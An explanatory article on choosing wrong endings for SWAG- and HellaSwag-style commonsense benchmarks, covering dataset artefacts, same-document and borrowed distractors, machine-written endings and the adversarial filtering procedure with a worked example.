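# Choosing wrong endings for SWAG-style benchmarks: adversarial filtering and the artefacts it leaves

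## What next-segment benchmarks ask, and how wrong endings can give the answer away

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. In a next-segment benchmark, the model reads the opening of a passage and picks which of several candidate texts comes next. The two best-known are SWAG, from 2018, and its successor HellaSwag, from 2019. Both are meant to measure commonsense inference, which here means knowing what usually follows in an everyday situation.

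The format is attractive because any passage supplies its own right answer, and a computer can do the marking. But a person or program has to write the wrong answers, and this tends to leave traces in them. If the traces are regular enough, a model can find the right ending without reading the passage.

### A question from SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) opens with a question that begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The model has to finish the second sentence with one of four endings: "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll", "smiles with someone as the music plays", "is in the crowd, watching the dancers" or "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

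The text before the choice is the context. The ending about the keys is the gold ending, the one counted as correct, and it is usually the text that came next in the source. The other three are distractors. Random guessing among four endings scores 25% on average, which is the chance level for both SWAG and HellaSwag. People do much better. On 100 SWAG questions, the majority vote of five crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) matched the gold ending 88% of the time, and the paper's first author, working alone, scored 85%.

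SWAG has about 113,000 questions, built from captions of consecutive moments in a video. Some captions describe YouTube clips of activities such as gymnastics, and others describe films. The builders cut the second caption after its subject, here "She", and kept the rest as the gold ending. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a filtering procedure replaced those that were easy to spot. To make HellaSwag, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) kept the YouTube captions, dropped the films and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The result has 70,000 questions, on which the majority vote of five people is right 95.6% of the time.

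Developers still report HellaSwag seven years after its release, above all for small open models. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, gives 75.19% for a single researcher's model with about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *HobbyLM* (2026) gives 43.66% for a model a tenth of that size, and Google lists 72.2% and 78.6% for its small models E2B and E4B. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 550 billion parameters, gives 90.51% for that model and between 88.88% and 90.92% for four large competitors. The evaluators did not all use the same settings, so small differences between these reports mean little. Still, the small models' scores span about 35 points and the large models' only about two, which suggests that the test is now mainly useful for comparing small models.

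### Three ways to score a model

Researchers put these questions to a model in three ways, and the choice can move the result by tens of points.

The builders of SWAG and HellaSwag mostly fine-tuned classifiers. They took a model, showed it a training split of questions together with the answers (73,000 questions in SWAG), and adjusted it until it favoured the gold endings. For a context $c$ and endings $e_1, \dots, e_4$ such a model computes one number $f(c, e_i)$ per ending, and a function called the softmax turns the four numbers into probabilities:

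$$p_i = \frac{\exp f(c, e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \exp f(c, e_j)}$$

Training raises the probability the model gives the gold ending, and at test time the model picks the ending with the highest probability. The model can learn anything that separates gold endings from distractors across the training split, whether or not it has to do with common sense.

Log-likelihood scoring needs no training on the benchmark. The evaluator appends each ending to the context in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the language model gives to the ending's tokens (words or parts of words). In the notation of Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, an answer $a_i$ after a context $x$ gets the score

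$$\ell_i = \sum_{j} \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

where $a_i^j$ is the answer's $j$-th token and $a_i^{<j}$ the tokens before it. Every extra token lowers this sum, so the raw score favours short endings. Suppose one ending has four tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and another has eight tokens with an average of −1.5. The sums are −8 and −12, and the short ending wins, although the model finds the long one more predictable word for word.

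The usual remedy is to divide by length. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) reports HellaSwag scores for five small models with and without this correction. The best model rises from 44.21% to 57.79%, and the other four gain 11 to 12 points each. Evaluators variously measure length in tokens, characters or bytes. Qian and colleagues also describe a different correction, which subtracts the log-probability of the ending with no question in front of it. This removes the credit an ending gets just for being a common phrase.

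In the third method, the prompt lists the four endings under letters and the model replies with a letter, as in a multiple-choice exam. This suits chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for base models, which have had only their first training on raw text, while checking a generated answer is standard after the later training. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, divides its models the same way.

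An evaluator can also show a model the lettered list and compare the probabilities of the letters. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, did this with 22 models, without solved examples in the prompt, and then scored the same models by the likelihood of the full endings. On HellaSwag the models averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full endings. On MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, they did better with letters, averaging 63.6% against 40.1% for likelihood. Lee, Jung and colleagues guess that likelihood scoring suits tasks like HellaSwag because language models learn by continuing text. The gap may narrow as models grow, since Qian and colleagues, who worked with other tests in four European languages, found the letter format more competitive in larger models. The HellaSwag figures support the view in *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such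 evaluations, that a benchmark score is generally uninterpretable without these details.

The scoring method also affects which flaws in the distractors matter. A classifier fine-tuned on thousands of examples can learn quirks in how the distractors were written. A base model scored by log-likelihood doesn't get that training, so a flaw should help it only if it makes the gold ending more probable as text than the distractors, for instance because the gold ending is phrased more smoothly.

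### How earlier tests leaked their answers

SWAG's builders filtered their distractors because of what researchers had just found in older datasets, including SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. SNLI's makers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and had them write three more, the hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely false. A model gets a premise and one hypothesis and has to say which of the three kinds the hypothesis is.

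Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label should be almost impossible to predict without the premise, but the classifier got 67.0% of the SNLI test questions right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied text, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against a baseline of about 35%.

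The workers wrote each type of hypothesis in recognisable ways. Given a premise about a woman who sells bamboo sticks, a worker wrote a false hypothesis in which she is "not" taking money and a possible one in which she sells them to help provide for her family. Across the corpus, words such as "nobody" and "never" were associated with false hypotheses, stated purposes with ones that might be true, and generic nouns such as "animal" with true ones. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens belonged to the "might be true" class. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions partly caused these patterns, because the sample answers in them replaced dogs with animals and added a purpose clause.

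Such a pattern is an artefact, a regularity that comes from how the data was made and that separates right answers from wrong ones. A shortcut is a way of answering that uses an artefact instead of the ability under test. Gururangan and colleagues stress that an artefact does not make any single question incorrect. A false hypothesis containing "not" may be perfectly good, but the word becomes a problem when so many of the false hypotheses contain it.

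Stronger models seem to have used the same shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into questions their premise-blind classifier got right and questions it got wrong. ESIM, one of the better systems of the time, scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second. Some of that drop may come from questions that are harder for other reasons, but those are unlikely to explain the whole 21-point gap.

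Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six of the ten. The largest relative gains came on datasets whose hypotheses were written by people. But the model also did well on one dataset that a program had derived from older annotations, scoring 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%. This was better than any previously published result for that dataset.

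Story Cloze is closer to SWAG in form. A model reads four sentences of a short story and chooses between a right and a wrong fifth sentence. The same worker wrote both endings to a story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the right one, and each ending had to be "realistic and sensible" when read without the story. Nine simple baselines all stayed near chance (50%). Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then trained a linear classifier on the length of each ending and on short sequences of its words and characters. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time without seeing the stories.

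The classifier used small differences between the endings. Wrong endings averaged 8.47 words and right ones 8.75; wrong endings also had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". The classifier had no access to the story, but it beat a language model that Schwartz and colleagues tested with the story included. The language model got 55% when it chose the ending with the higher probability after the story, and 67.7% when that probability was divided by the ending's probability without the story (the same correction that Qian and colleagues describe).

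Having a language model write the sentences does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI's human-written sentences scored 82% and 88% on a set written by GPT-4, against 64% and 72% on SNLI itself. GPT-4 had apparently picked up the crowd workers' habits and repeated them more consistently. SWAG also pairs human-written gold endings with machine-written distractors, so a model could do well just by recognising machine prose, as Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) point out in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*.

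Artefacts damage construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Answer format may threaten it too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. A shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Much of the format effect came from tests in which another language model grades free-text answers, so the finding applies only loosely to multiple choice.

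### What a good distractor has to do

A distractor has to be wrong in its context, or the question has a second right ending. It has to be sensible on its own, or a reader can rule it out without the context. It also has to match the correct ending in length, vocabulary and grammar, or a classifier can tell them apart by style.

SWAG's distractors were often flawed. Zellers and colleagues took 100 questions that their best model had answered wrongly and asked workers why the gold ending was better than the model's choice. A little over half of the reasons were the intended one, that the gold ending fitted the situation better. About 18% were that the distractor was malformed, 14% that it was implausible in any context, and 12% that both endings seemed equally likely. The model had failed all of these questions, so the shares in the whole set may differ.

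The piano question shows why it is hard to meet all three demands at once. The ending "smiles with someone as the music plays" is fluent and sensible, but it is not clearly wrong, because a pianist may well smile at another musician. A writer could make it wrong by adding that she does not touch the piano, but that would bring back the negation that gave away answers in SNLI. An ending in which she pours batter into a pan would be sensible and plainly wrong here, but a model could rule it out just because it has nothing to do with stages or music. If the writer kept the musical words and had her smile with the keys as the bench plays, the ending would be wrong in any context.

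SWAG's builders used a filter that detected only stylistic cues, and they knowingly left in events that are unlikely in any context, such as "riding a horse using a hose". Crowd workers then removed gibberish and any distractor they judged the best ending, but endings that were merely ridiculous could stay.

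## Choosing where the wrong endings come from

A benchmark builder can take wrong endings from other passages of the same document, borrow real endings from other items, or have a language model or paid workers write new ones. Real text has no machine or crowd-worker habits in it, but the builder has to find a piece that fits the context, though not so well that it becomes a second right ending. Models and paid workers can fit an ending to the context much more easily, but their endings tend to share a recognisable style.

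### Later passages of the same document

*CHAPTERBREAK* (Sun, Thai and Iyyer, 2022) tests whether language models use the distant parts of a long text. The context is up to 8,000 tokens of a story and stops at the end of a chapter. The gold ending is the first 128 tokens of the next chapter, and the five distractors are the first 128 tokens of later chapters in the same book. Sun and colleagues score models by log-likelihood, and chance accuracy is 16.7%.

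One example comes from Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, whose hero, Billy Pilgrim, travels in time. The context ends as he returns to the night in 1967 when a flying saucer kidnapped him. The correct ending is the opening of the next chapter, which begins "Billy Pilgrim could not sleep on his daughter's wedding night" and gives his age as forty-four. Thousands of words earlier, a licence plate dates a scene to 1967, which makes him forty-four. One distractor also names Billy but describes how aliens see the universe, and another is about wartime trains, which the context has just described at length.

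ChapterBreak has 241 items from 17 old books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and 7,355 items from 1,202 stories on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. In each item, all six candidates are chapter openings by the same author, so authorship, genre and length are almost no help in picking the right one.

The 2022 scores were low. Three models designed for long inputs got between 22% and 27% on the two sets, and GPT-2, an older model that reads only about 1,000 tokens, got 23% and 24%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 36% on the books and 28% on the fan fiction, though Sun and colleagues could afford to run it on only 200 items in total. SuffixLM, a small model they trained for this task, did best, with 52% on the books and 41% on the fan fiction. It turns each 128-token segment into a vector (a list of numbers) and learns to predict the vector of the next segment. With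 only 241 book items, a score near 25% has a margin of error of five or six points, so the ranking of the weaker models on the books is unreliable.

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues replaced the distractors with chapter openings from other books. SuffixLM then "almost solved" the task, especially when those books came from the other collection, so that fan fiction was paired with old novels. Different books have different characters, places and rare words, so a model can pick the right ending just by matching these to the context. Distractors from the same book share many of those names, which removes the easiest shortcut.

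A weaker form of the same shortcut remains. *RANKGEN* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tried a rule that picks the candidate with the most words in common with the context. Given the last 256 tokens of context, the rule scored 37.3% on ChapterBreak's books and 28.7% on its fan fiction, about the same as GPT-3 with up to 2,048 tokens. The next chapter often stays with the people and places of the last page, while a later chapter has moved away from them. Sun and colleagues labelled 300 of the fan-fiction transitions by hand, and in 62% of them the story continued within a day. Some of this overlap is fair evidence about what comes next, but counting shared words can pick it up without understanding the plot.

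The scoring method also accounts for some of the low scores, since a language model may give a passage a high probability just because its words are common. Krishna and colleagues corrected for this in a medium-sized version of GPT-2 by subtracting the passage's log-probability without the context, as Qian and colleagues describe. With 256 tokens of context, the correction raised the score on ChapterBreak's books from 20.3% to 38.2%, well above what the three long-input models reached with 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and no correction. Sun and colleagues may be right to conclude that such models make poor use of distant context, but uncorrected scores are weak evidence for it. On HellaSwag, the same correction lowered the score from 36.8% to 32.9%.

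### Chapter numbers and unsolvable items

Real passages also contain clues to their position in the text. If the context covers Chapters I and II, a candidate that begins "Chapter III" is plainly the next one. Sun had found earlier that language models memorise chapter numbers in long contexts, so ChapterBreak gives every distractor the same chapter number as the gold ending.

This did not catch everything. For *Beyond Prompts*, Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues (2024) reused the fan-fiction items in a test of memory in long conversations. They found that candidates often still contained their chapter number, and deleted the numbers, although no model seemed to use them. The numbers may have survived because Sun and colleagues adjusted only the start of each candidate and left in the comments that fan-fiction writers had put in their main text.

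Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also tried to solve items themselves and found some "near impossible", because the next chapter switched to another character, place or period and nothing in the context pointed to it. They kept four items. The labels that Sun and colleagues gave their 300 transitions support this explanation only weakly. All the models failed on 89 of them. The location changed in 64% of these failures and in 68% of the whole sample, so a change of location did not make an item harder. The character in focus changed a little more often in the failures, at 43% against 36%.

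Castillo-Bolado and colleagues add that about 60% of ChapterBreak's items are known to have no solution, but they cite no source for the figure. If it were right, a perfect reader would solve 40% of the items, guess one in six of the rest correctly, and score about 50%. The fan fiction scores are consistent with this, since the best is 46%, from a version of SuffixLM with extra training on such stories. But a model that Krishna and colleagues trained to match contexts with continuations scored 64.3% on the old novels. Either the novels have far fewer unsolvable items or the model picked up cues that a reader would not use.

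A human score would help settle the matter, but ChapterBreak has none. Sun and colleagues explain that crowd workers would have to read thousands of words per question, and that the researchers could not afford to make sure the workers read the context rather than skimmed it. They also concede that some authors mean their chapter openings to be unpredictable.

### Shorter distances

A more recent benchmark takes its distractors from much closer to the gold ending. Chavan and Mostow (2025), in *Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension In LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction*, collected about 400 children's stories in each of English, Swahili and Hausa from the African Storybooks website and made 10,000 questions per language. A program takes three to ten sentences of a story as the context and the next sentence as the gold ending. The single distractor is a random sentence from two to ten sentences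 further on. In one sample question, Chicken and Millipede go to play football, and Chicken is the goalkeeper. Millipede scores three goals in the gold ending, and Chicken swallows Millipede in the distractor.

With chance at 50%, three models from 2024 scored about 81% in English. In Hausa, GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% and Llama 3 70B only 59%. In English, the distractor's distance was the best predictor of a correct answer for all three models, and nearer distractors were harder. Length mattered too, but Chavan and Mostow's account of it is inconsistent. In their regression analysis, longer distractors were harder for some models in Swahili and Hausa, but in their error counts, shorter ones caused more mistakes.

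A builder can therefore set the difficulty by choosing the distance, but very near sentences may also be good continuations. In one item, the context is about flying and ends with the narrator remarking that an airplane is the closest they can get to it. The gold ending is "Have you ever been in an airplane?" and the distractor is "We are speeding along the runway." All three models chose the distractor. Chavan and Mostow attribute this to a habit of continuing the story, but a careful reader could defend the same choice. They also found that errors peaked when the two sentences were about equally probable and equally close in meaning to the context. Poor reasoning by the models could produce that pattern, but so could many of these items having two right endings.

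### Endings borrowed from other items

Another way to get real text is to reuse the right endings of other questions. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced the most careful version, the adversarial matching in VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning). Each VCR item asks a question about a still from a film. The model chooses one of four answers, then one of four rationales for the right answer. The dataset has 290,000 questions, and crowd workers wrote only correct answers and rationales. Each correct answer also serves as a wrong answer to exactly three other questions, so it is right in a quarter of its appearances.

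The procedure uses two language models to decide which questions get which answers. For question $q_i$ and the right answer $r_j$ to some other question, it computes a weight:

$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{\text{rel}}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log\left(1 - P_{\text{sim}}(r_i, r_j)\right)$$

$P_{\text{rel}}$ estimates how relevant the borrowed answer is to the question, and $P_{\text{sim}}$ how close it is in meaning to the real answer $r_i$. The first term raises the weight of relevant answers. The second falls steeply as the borrowed answer approaches the right one, which makes a second right ending less likely. An algorithm then pairs questions with answers to maximise the total weight, and repeats this for each further distractor. In later rounds it also compares each candidate with the question's existing distractors, so that they differ from one another. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between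 relevance to the question and difference from the right answer. The builders asked crowd workers to answer questions made with several values of $\lambda$ and kept one at which people scored above 90%.

The balancing worked as intended. After training on the choices alone, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 27.7% on the answers and 26.2% on the rationales, close to the 25% expected by chance. *From Recognition to Cognition* contrasts this result with SWAG, raises the same objection to SWAG as Trichelair and colleagues, and calls the shortcut "authorship identification".

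But the balance applies only to an answer on its own. When BERT also got the question, but still not the picture, it chose the right answer 53.9% of the time and the right rationale 64.5% of the time. Some of that is sensible guessing, and some is probably due to shared wording, because one worker wrote the question, answer and rationale together, while a borrowed rationale came from someone writing about another scene. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the correct rationale repeats much of the correct answer, including the tags for two people in the picture and the word "speaking". A model can look for that overlap without working out why the answer is right.

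### Story Cloze with two sets of wrong endings

The Story Cloze test, in which a model chooses the fifth sentence of a short story, allows a direct comparison between borrowed and purpose-written distractors. Its training stories have no wrong endings, so anyone training a classifier on them had to produce some. *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017) first drew ten random endings from other stories for each story. Some were too clearly unconnected, so it also tried the ten endings that shared the most nouns and pronouns with the story. This second method resembles the relevance half of adversarial matching, but nothing in it stops a borrowed ending from being right.

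Researchers who build speech models, which learn from recorded speech rather than written text, now report both kinds. *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (2023) tested its models on two spoken versions of Story Cloze. Topic StoryCloze pairs the right ending with a random ending from another story, while spoken StoryCloze keeps the wrong ending that a crowd worker wrote. The models came within about 15% of human performance on Topic StoryCloze. The gap was much wider on spoken StoryCloze, which depends more on cause and the order of events.

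In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in newer systems. Their largest model, trained on six million hours of speech, scored 90.5% with random endings and 63.2% with the original ones, where chance is 50% for both. They also trained ordinary text models on transcripts. The largest of three training runs used a bigger model and a hundred times as much data as the smallest. Its score was higher with random endings, at 89.2% compared with 75.4%, but only slightly higher with the original ones, at 54.6% compared with 53.4%. Random endings therefore mostly measure whether a model can follow a topic, which is a reasonable test for a weak model but not very informative for a strong one.

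Larger models can do well on the original endings. GPT-3 scored 83.2% on the written version in tests by Krishna and colleagues. The endings also contain clues to the answer, since a classifier built by Schwartz and colleagues found the right ending without the story. This is partly because the endings come from different writing tasks. In the training stories, one person wrote all five sentences of each story. For the test items, a worker received four sentences and wrote one ending to complete the story and another to spoil it.

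### Same-book and machine-written endings compared

Krishna and colleagues built RankGen, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, to rank a text generator's outputs by how well each one follows the context. For the wrong continuations in its training data, they used human-written text from elsewhere in the same document and text generated by T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. They first trained T5-XXL further on half of their data, then used it to continue contexts from the other half. They trained one version of RankGen with each kind of wrong continuation and a third with both.

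They also tested how well other models distinguish each kind of wrong ending from the gold one, using 256 tokens of context and one distractor. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, ranked the gold ending above a random passage from the same book 72.9% of the time. Against machine-written endings, its accuracy averaged 26.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-2 XL had written the distractor itself, accuracy fell to 1.7% for books and 4.6% for Wikipedia articles. Language models assign high probability to machine-written text, especially their own.

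The same endings are easy for a trained classifier. The version of RankGen that learned from machine-written endings picked the human one 91.9% of the time. One measurable difference between machine and human text is repetition. With a common sampling method, 19.5% of the tokens in text from the four generators that Krishna and colleagues used also occurred among the 20 preceding tokens, compared with 15.4% in human text. A benchmark with unfiltered machine-written distractors could therefore look very hard under log-likelihood scoring and very easy after training, and neither score would measure how well the model understood the context.

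The results below all come from Krishna and colleagues. The first three rows use old books, and the RankGen model in the last column was trained with only same-book distractors.

| Test and its wrong endings | Chance | Most shared words | GPT-2 XL | RankGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random passage from the same book | 50% | 79.4% | 72.9% | 99.1% |
| One hard passage from the same book | 50% | 55.9% | 54.6% | 77.4% |
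| One machine-written ending | 50% | 40.2% | 21.5% | 69.8% |
| ChapterBreak, old books (later chapters) | 16.7% | 37.3% | 21.6% | 64.3% |
| Story Cloze, 2016 (written by crowd workers) | 50% | 39.9% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| HellaSwag (machine-written, then filtered) | 25% | 27.4% | 48.2% | 39.3% |

Random passages from the same book are weak distractors, since picking the ending that shares the most words with the context beats GPT-2 XL and even GPT-3, which got 77.3%. The same rule scores below chance on machine-written endings and on Story Cloze. This is also a leak, because the wrong ending there tends to repeat more of the context than the right one, so picking the ending with fewer shared words would score about 60%. HellaSwag is the only one where word overlap reveals almost nothing about which ending is right.

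For the hard passages in the second row, Krishna and colleagues had a trained RankGen score every 128-word stretch of the document and took one of the ten it rated as the best continuations. The accuracy of word counting dropped nearly to chance. The English teachers and writers they recruited fell from 94.5% to 82.0% on the books, but only from 91.0% to 90.5% on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, the selection made the test much harder for models and barely harder for people. On the books, it probably also picked some passages that could really have come next.

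The two kinds of distractor also require different skills, and learning to recognise machine prose evidently teaches a model little about which passage comes next. The RankGen model trained only on machine-written endings scored 80.2% on random same-book passages, hardly better than word counting, and 52.5% on the hard ones. On ChapterBreak's books it scored 33.6%, about half the score of the version trained on same-book text.

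### What speaks for each source

Same-document passages are the natural choice for long contexts. Nobody has to write them, they share the gold ending's style and so cannot give it away, and a book supplies dozens of candidates with the right names and setting. They suit log-likelihood scoring better than raw machine text does, provided the evaluator corrects for passages that are probable after any context. The builder should choose passages close to the context and remove numbers, dates and other clues to their order. Some items will still have no solution, so the builder needs to measure human accuracy on the set, which takes much less work with one-page contexts than with 8,000-token ones.

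Borrowed endings are best when models will train on the benchmark, because adversarial matching balances the endings by construction and needs no filter afterwards. However, it requires a large collection of endings on similar subjects. VCR had hundreds of thousands to match, but a set of a few hundred items on unrelated topics would end up close to topic StoryCloze.

A language model can write as many endings as the builder wants for any context, even a two-line caption with no later text to draw on, as in SWAG. This is the main reason to use model-written endings despite the filtering they need.

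People are the most expensive source of wrong endings, but they can write an ending with a particular mistake, such as an effect that comes before its cause, and know that it is wrong. Story Cloze's original endings showed differences between models that seemed to have nearly solved the task on topic StoryCloze. They would be an even better test if people had written the right and wrong endings under the same instructions.

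A builder could also mix sources within an item, using one machine-written distractor and one passage from the same document. A model that recognises machine prose could then rule out the first, but that skill would probably not help much with the second, since RankGen scored 52.5% on hard same-book passages after training on machine text.

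## Generating wrong endings and filtering them against a model

A trained classifier can easily recognise raw machine-written endings, so Zellers and colleagues had their model write far more endings for SWAG than they needed and kept the few that a classifier mistook for real captions. They called this selection adversarial filtering.

### From captions to unfinished sentences

Each item began as two consecutive captions of the same video. The YouTube captions came from a dataset of 20,000 clips showing 203 kinds of activity. The 128,000 film captions came from scripts and from audio descriptions, which narrate films for blind viewers. Consecutive film captions can describe events far apart in time, so the builders dropped every pair with a gap of more than 25 seconds. They also dropped sentences that were very short, contained rare words or lacked a verb phrase.

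They considered two more datasets and rejected both because of how the captions were written. In one, many descriptions were fragments such as "first time we see people". In the other, crowd workers had looked at a picture and imagined what might happen next, so they used different tenses and language. Including either dataset would have made some gold endings differ in style from the rest.

A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, then split the second caption into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, show one of the resulting items. The first caption is "He is throwing darts at a target" and the second begins "Another man". The gold ending is "throws a dart at the target board", and the three distractors are "comes running in and shoots an arrow at a target", "is shown on the side of men" and "throws darts at a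 disk".

The cut falls after the subject, so all four endings complete the same sentence and a model can't use the subject to tell them apart. The generator's distractors have different flaws. The arrow ending is on topic but odd, the second is barely English, and the disk ending is so close to the gold ending that a reader could argue that it is also correct.

### Writing 1,023 endings for each context

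The generator was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Transformers, the design behind today's models, have since replaced LSTMs. The generator was trained first on pairs of sentences from books and then on pairs of captions, so that it would write in the style of the captions. A second model, trained to read the text backwards, provided another way to score endings.

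A language model trained on a caption may reproduce it word for word, which would make the "wrong" ending the right one. To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues split the captions into five parts and trained five generators, each on a different four. Each generator then produced endings only for the part it was not trained on.

The builders sampled endings from the model instead of using beam search, a common method that keeps several partial sentences at once and returns the most probable complete one. Beam search output is more predictable than human writing, and a classifier can easily tell the two apart by that alone. The builders describe their sampling as greedy, but greedy decoding usually means always taking the most probable next word, which gives only one ending per context, so they presumably drew words at random according to the model's probabilities. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues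 (2019) describe doing this for SWAG's successor, *HellaSwag*, for the same reason.

The generator produced 1,023 different endings for each context. The finished dataset has 92,221 different contexts, so the model wrote at least 94 million endings. As the builders wanted, the endings tended to use words that suited the topic but describe things that make little physical sense. For example, after a man pours egg batter into a pan, one distractor that survived filtering has him stir "the dough into a kite".

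Filtering reduced the 1,023 endings to nine. Crowd workers then checked five of them alongside the gold ending, and the other four were spares. Each question has three distractors. For 62% of questions, four distractors survived the check, and the builders set aside the one workers had rated most likely, which should have removed some endings that were also correct.

### What the filter should achieve

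Zellers and colleagues call a dataset adversarial for a model if the model does badly on it even after training on data of exactly the same kind. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ examples and a model $f$, they measure this as

$$I(\mathcal{D}, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\left(f_{\theta_i^*}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\right), \qquad \theta_i^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L\left(f_\theta, \mathcal{D} \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\right)$$

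Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers, and $L$ the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. The right-hand formula gives the $\theta$ obtained by training on every example except number $i$. The left-hand formula averages the error on the left-out example over all $N$ choices of $i$. The builder wants $I$ to be high, because a high average error means that training on the other examples did little to help the model with the one left out.

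This definition covers the kind of flaw that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. If a model can learn from thousands of hypotheses that those containing "nobody" are usually false, its error on the held-out hypothesis will be lower.

Maximising $I$ directly is infeasible. Computing it once would require training one model per example. There are also about $3 \times 10^{21}$ ways to choose nine endings from 1,023 for a single context, and the choices for different contexts interact because each context's distractors are part of the training data for all the others. The filtering loop is an approximation that holds out a fifth of the data at a time.

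### The filtering loop

Each context starts with nine endings assigned from its pool, and the other 1,014 stay in reserve. One round then has five steps.

1. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a filter model on the 80% to tell gold endings from the assigned wrong ones.
3. For each context in the 20%, have the model score the gold ending, the assigned endings and the reserve.
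4. Mark every assigned ending that scores below the gold ending as easy.
5. Replace up to two of the easy endings with higher-scoring ones from the reserve.

The next round makes a new random split and trains the filter model again. The rounds continue until the model's accuracy stops falling.

The loop swaps endings only in the 20% of contexts that the model did not train on, so it is a fair approximation of the leave-one-out measure. A model may have memorised its training contexts, so its scores there would be weak evidence of patterns that carry over to new items. In the held-out contexts, a wrong ending gets a low score only if the model has learned something general about wrong endings.

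Training a new model in each round prevents the filter from overshooting. Suppose gold endings average ten words and generated ones seven. The first model learns that long endings tend to be right, so the swaps bring in long distractors. If the distractors now average thirteen words, length still predicts the answer. A fixed model would keep choosing long distractors, but a newly trained one learns that long endings now tend to be wrong, so the swaps bring shorter ones back in. The process settles when the two groups have similar lengths.

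A context lands in the test portion about once in five rounds, and filtering replaces at most two of its endings each time. Replacing all nine therefore takes at least five turns in the test portion, or about 25 rounds on average. The quality of the replacements also depends on that round's filter model. When building HellaSwag, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues found that their filter model sometimes failed to learn anything and scored about 25%, and they replaced no endings in those rounds.

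The procedure requires one right answer and many wrong ones for each context, and the wrong ones can come from any source. Zellers and colleagues give the example of a missing-word test in which every word in the dictionary is a candidate. *PerCoR* (2025), a Persian sentence-completion benchmark, takes its wrong endings from the correct endings of other items and uses a variant of the procedure that adjusts the selection rule to minimise a language model's accuracy.

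### One round by hand

In a small example, a context has three assigned distractors and three endings in reserve, and has just been placed in the test portion. The filter model scores the gold ending 2.0. The scores of the six wrong endings, and what happens to each in this round, are as follows.

| Wrong ending | Score | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | assigned | in reserve |
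| B | 1.5 | assigned | assigned |
| C | 2.6 | assigned | assigned |
| D | 2.3 | in reserve | assigned |
| E | 1.0 | in reserve | in reserve |
| F | 0.2 | in reserve | in reserve |

Ending C already scores higher than the gold ending, so the program keeps it. A and B score below 2.0 and are easy for the model to identify as wrong. The program replaces A with D, the highest-scoring ending in reserve. It keeps B because the two endings still in reserve, E and F, score 1.0 and 0.2, lower than B's 1.5.

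The round lowers the softmax probability of the gold ending among the four options from 27.4% to 20.9%, which is below the 25% that an uninformed model would give. The item's loss, which the builder wants to increase, is the negative logarithm of that probability and rises from 1.30 to 1.56.

The order of the swaps matters a little. If the program had replaced B with D and then A with E, the context would have ended up with scores of 2.6, 2.3 and 1.0. This set is weaker than 2.6, 2.3 and 1.5, even though it took two swaps. The published algorithm does not fix an order, but replacing the weakest ending first is better.

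Zellers and colleagues also describe the replacement rule in two slightly different ways. In their algorithm, the new ending only has to score higher than the one it replaces. In their text, it has to be an ending the model gets wrong, so it must score higher than the gold ending. Both rules give the same result here, but if E had scored 1.8, only the algorithm's rule would have replaced B with E. This looser rule lets a context improve gradually when it has no really deceptive endings left.

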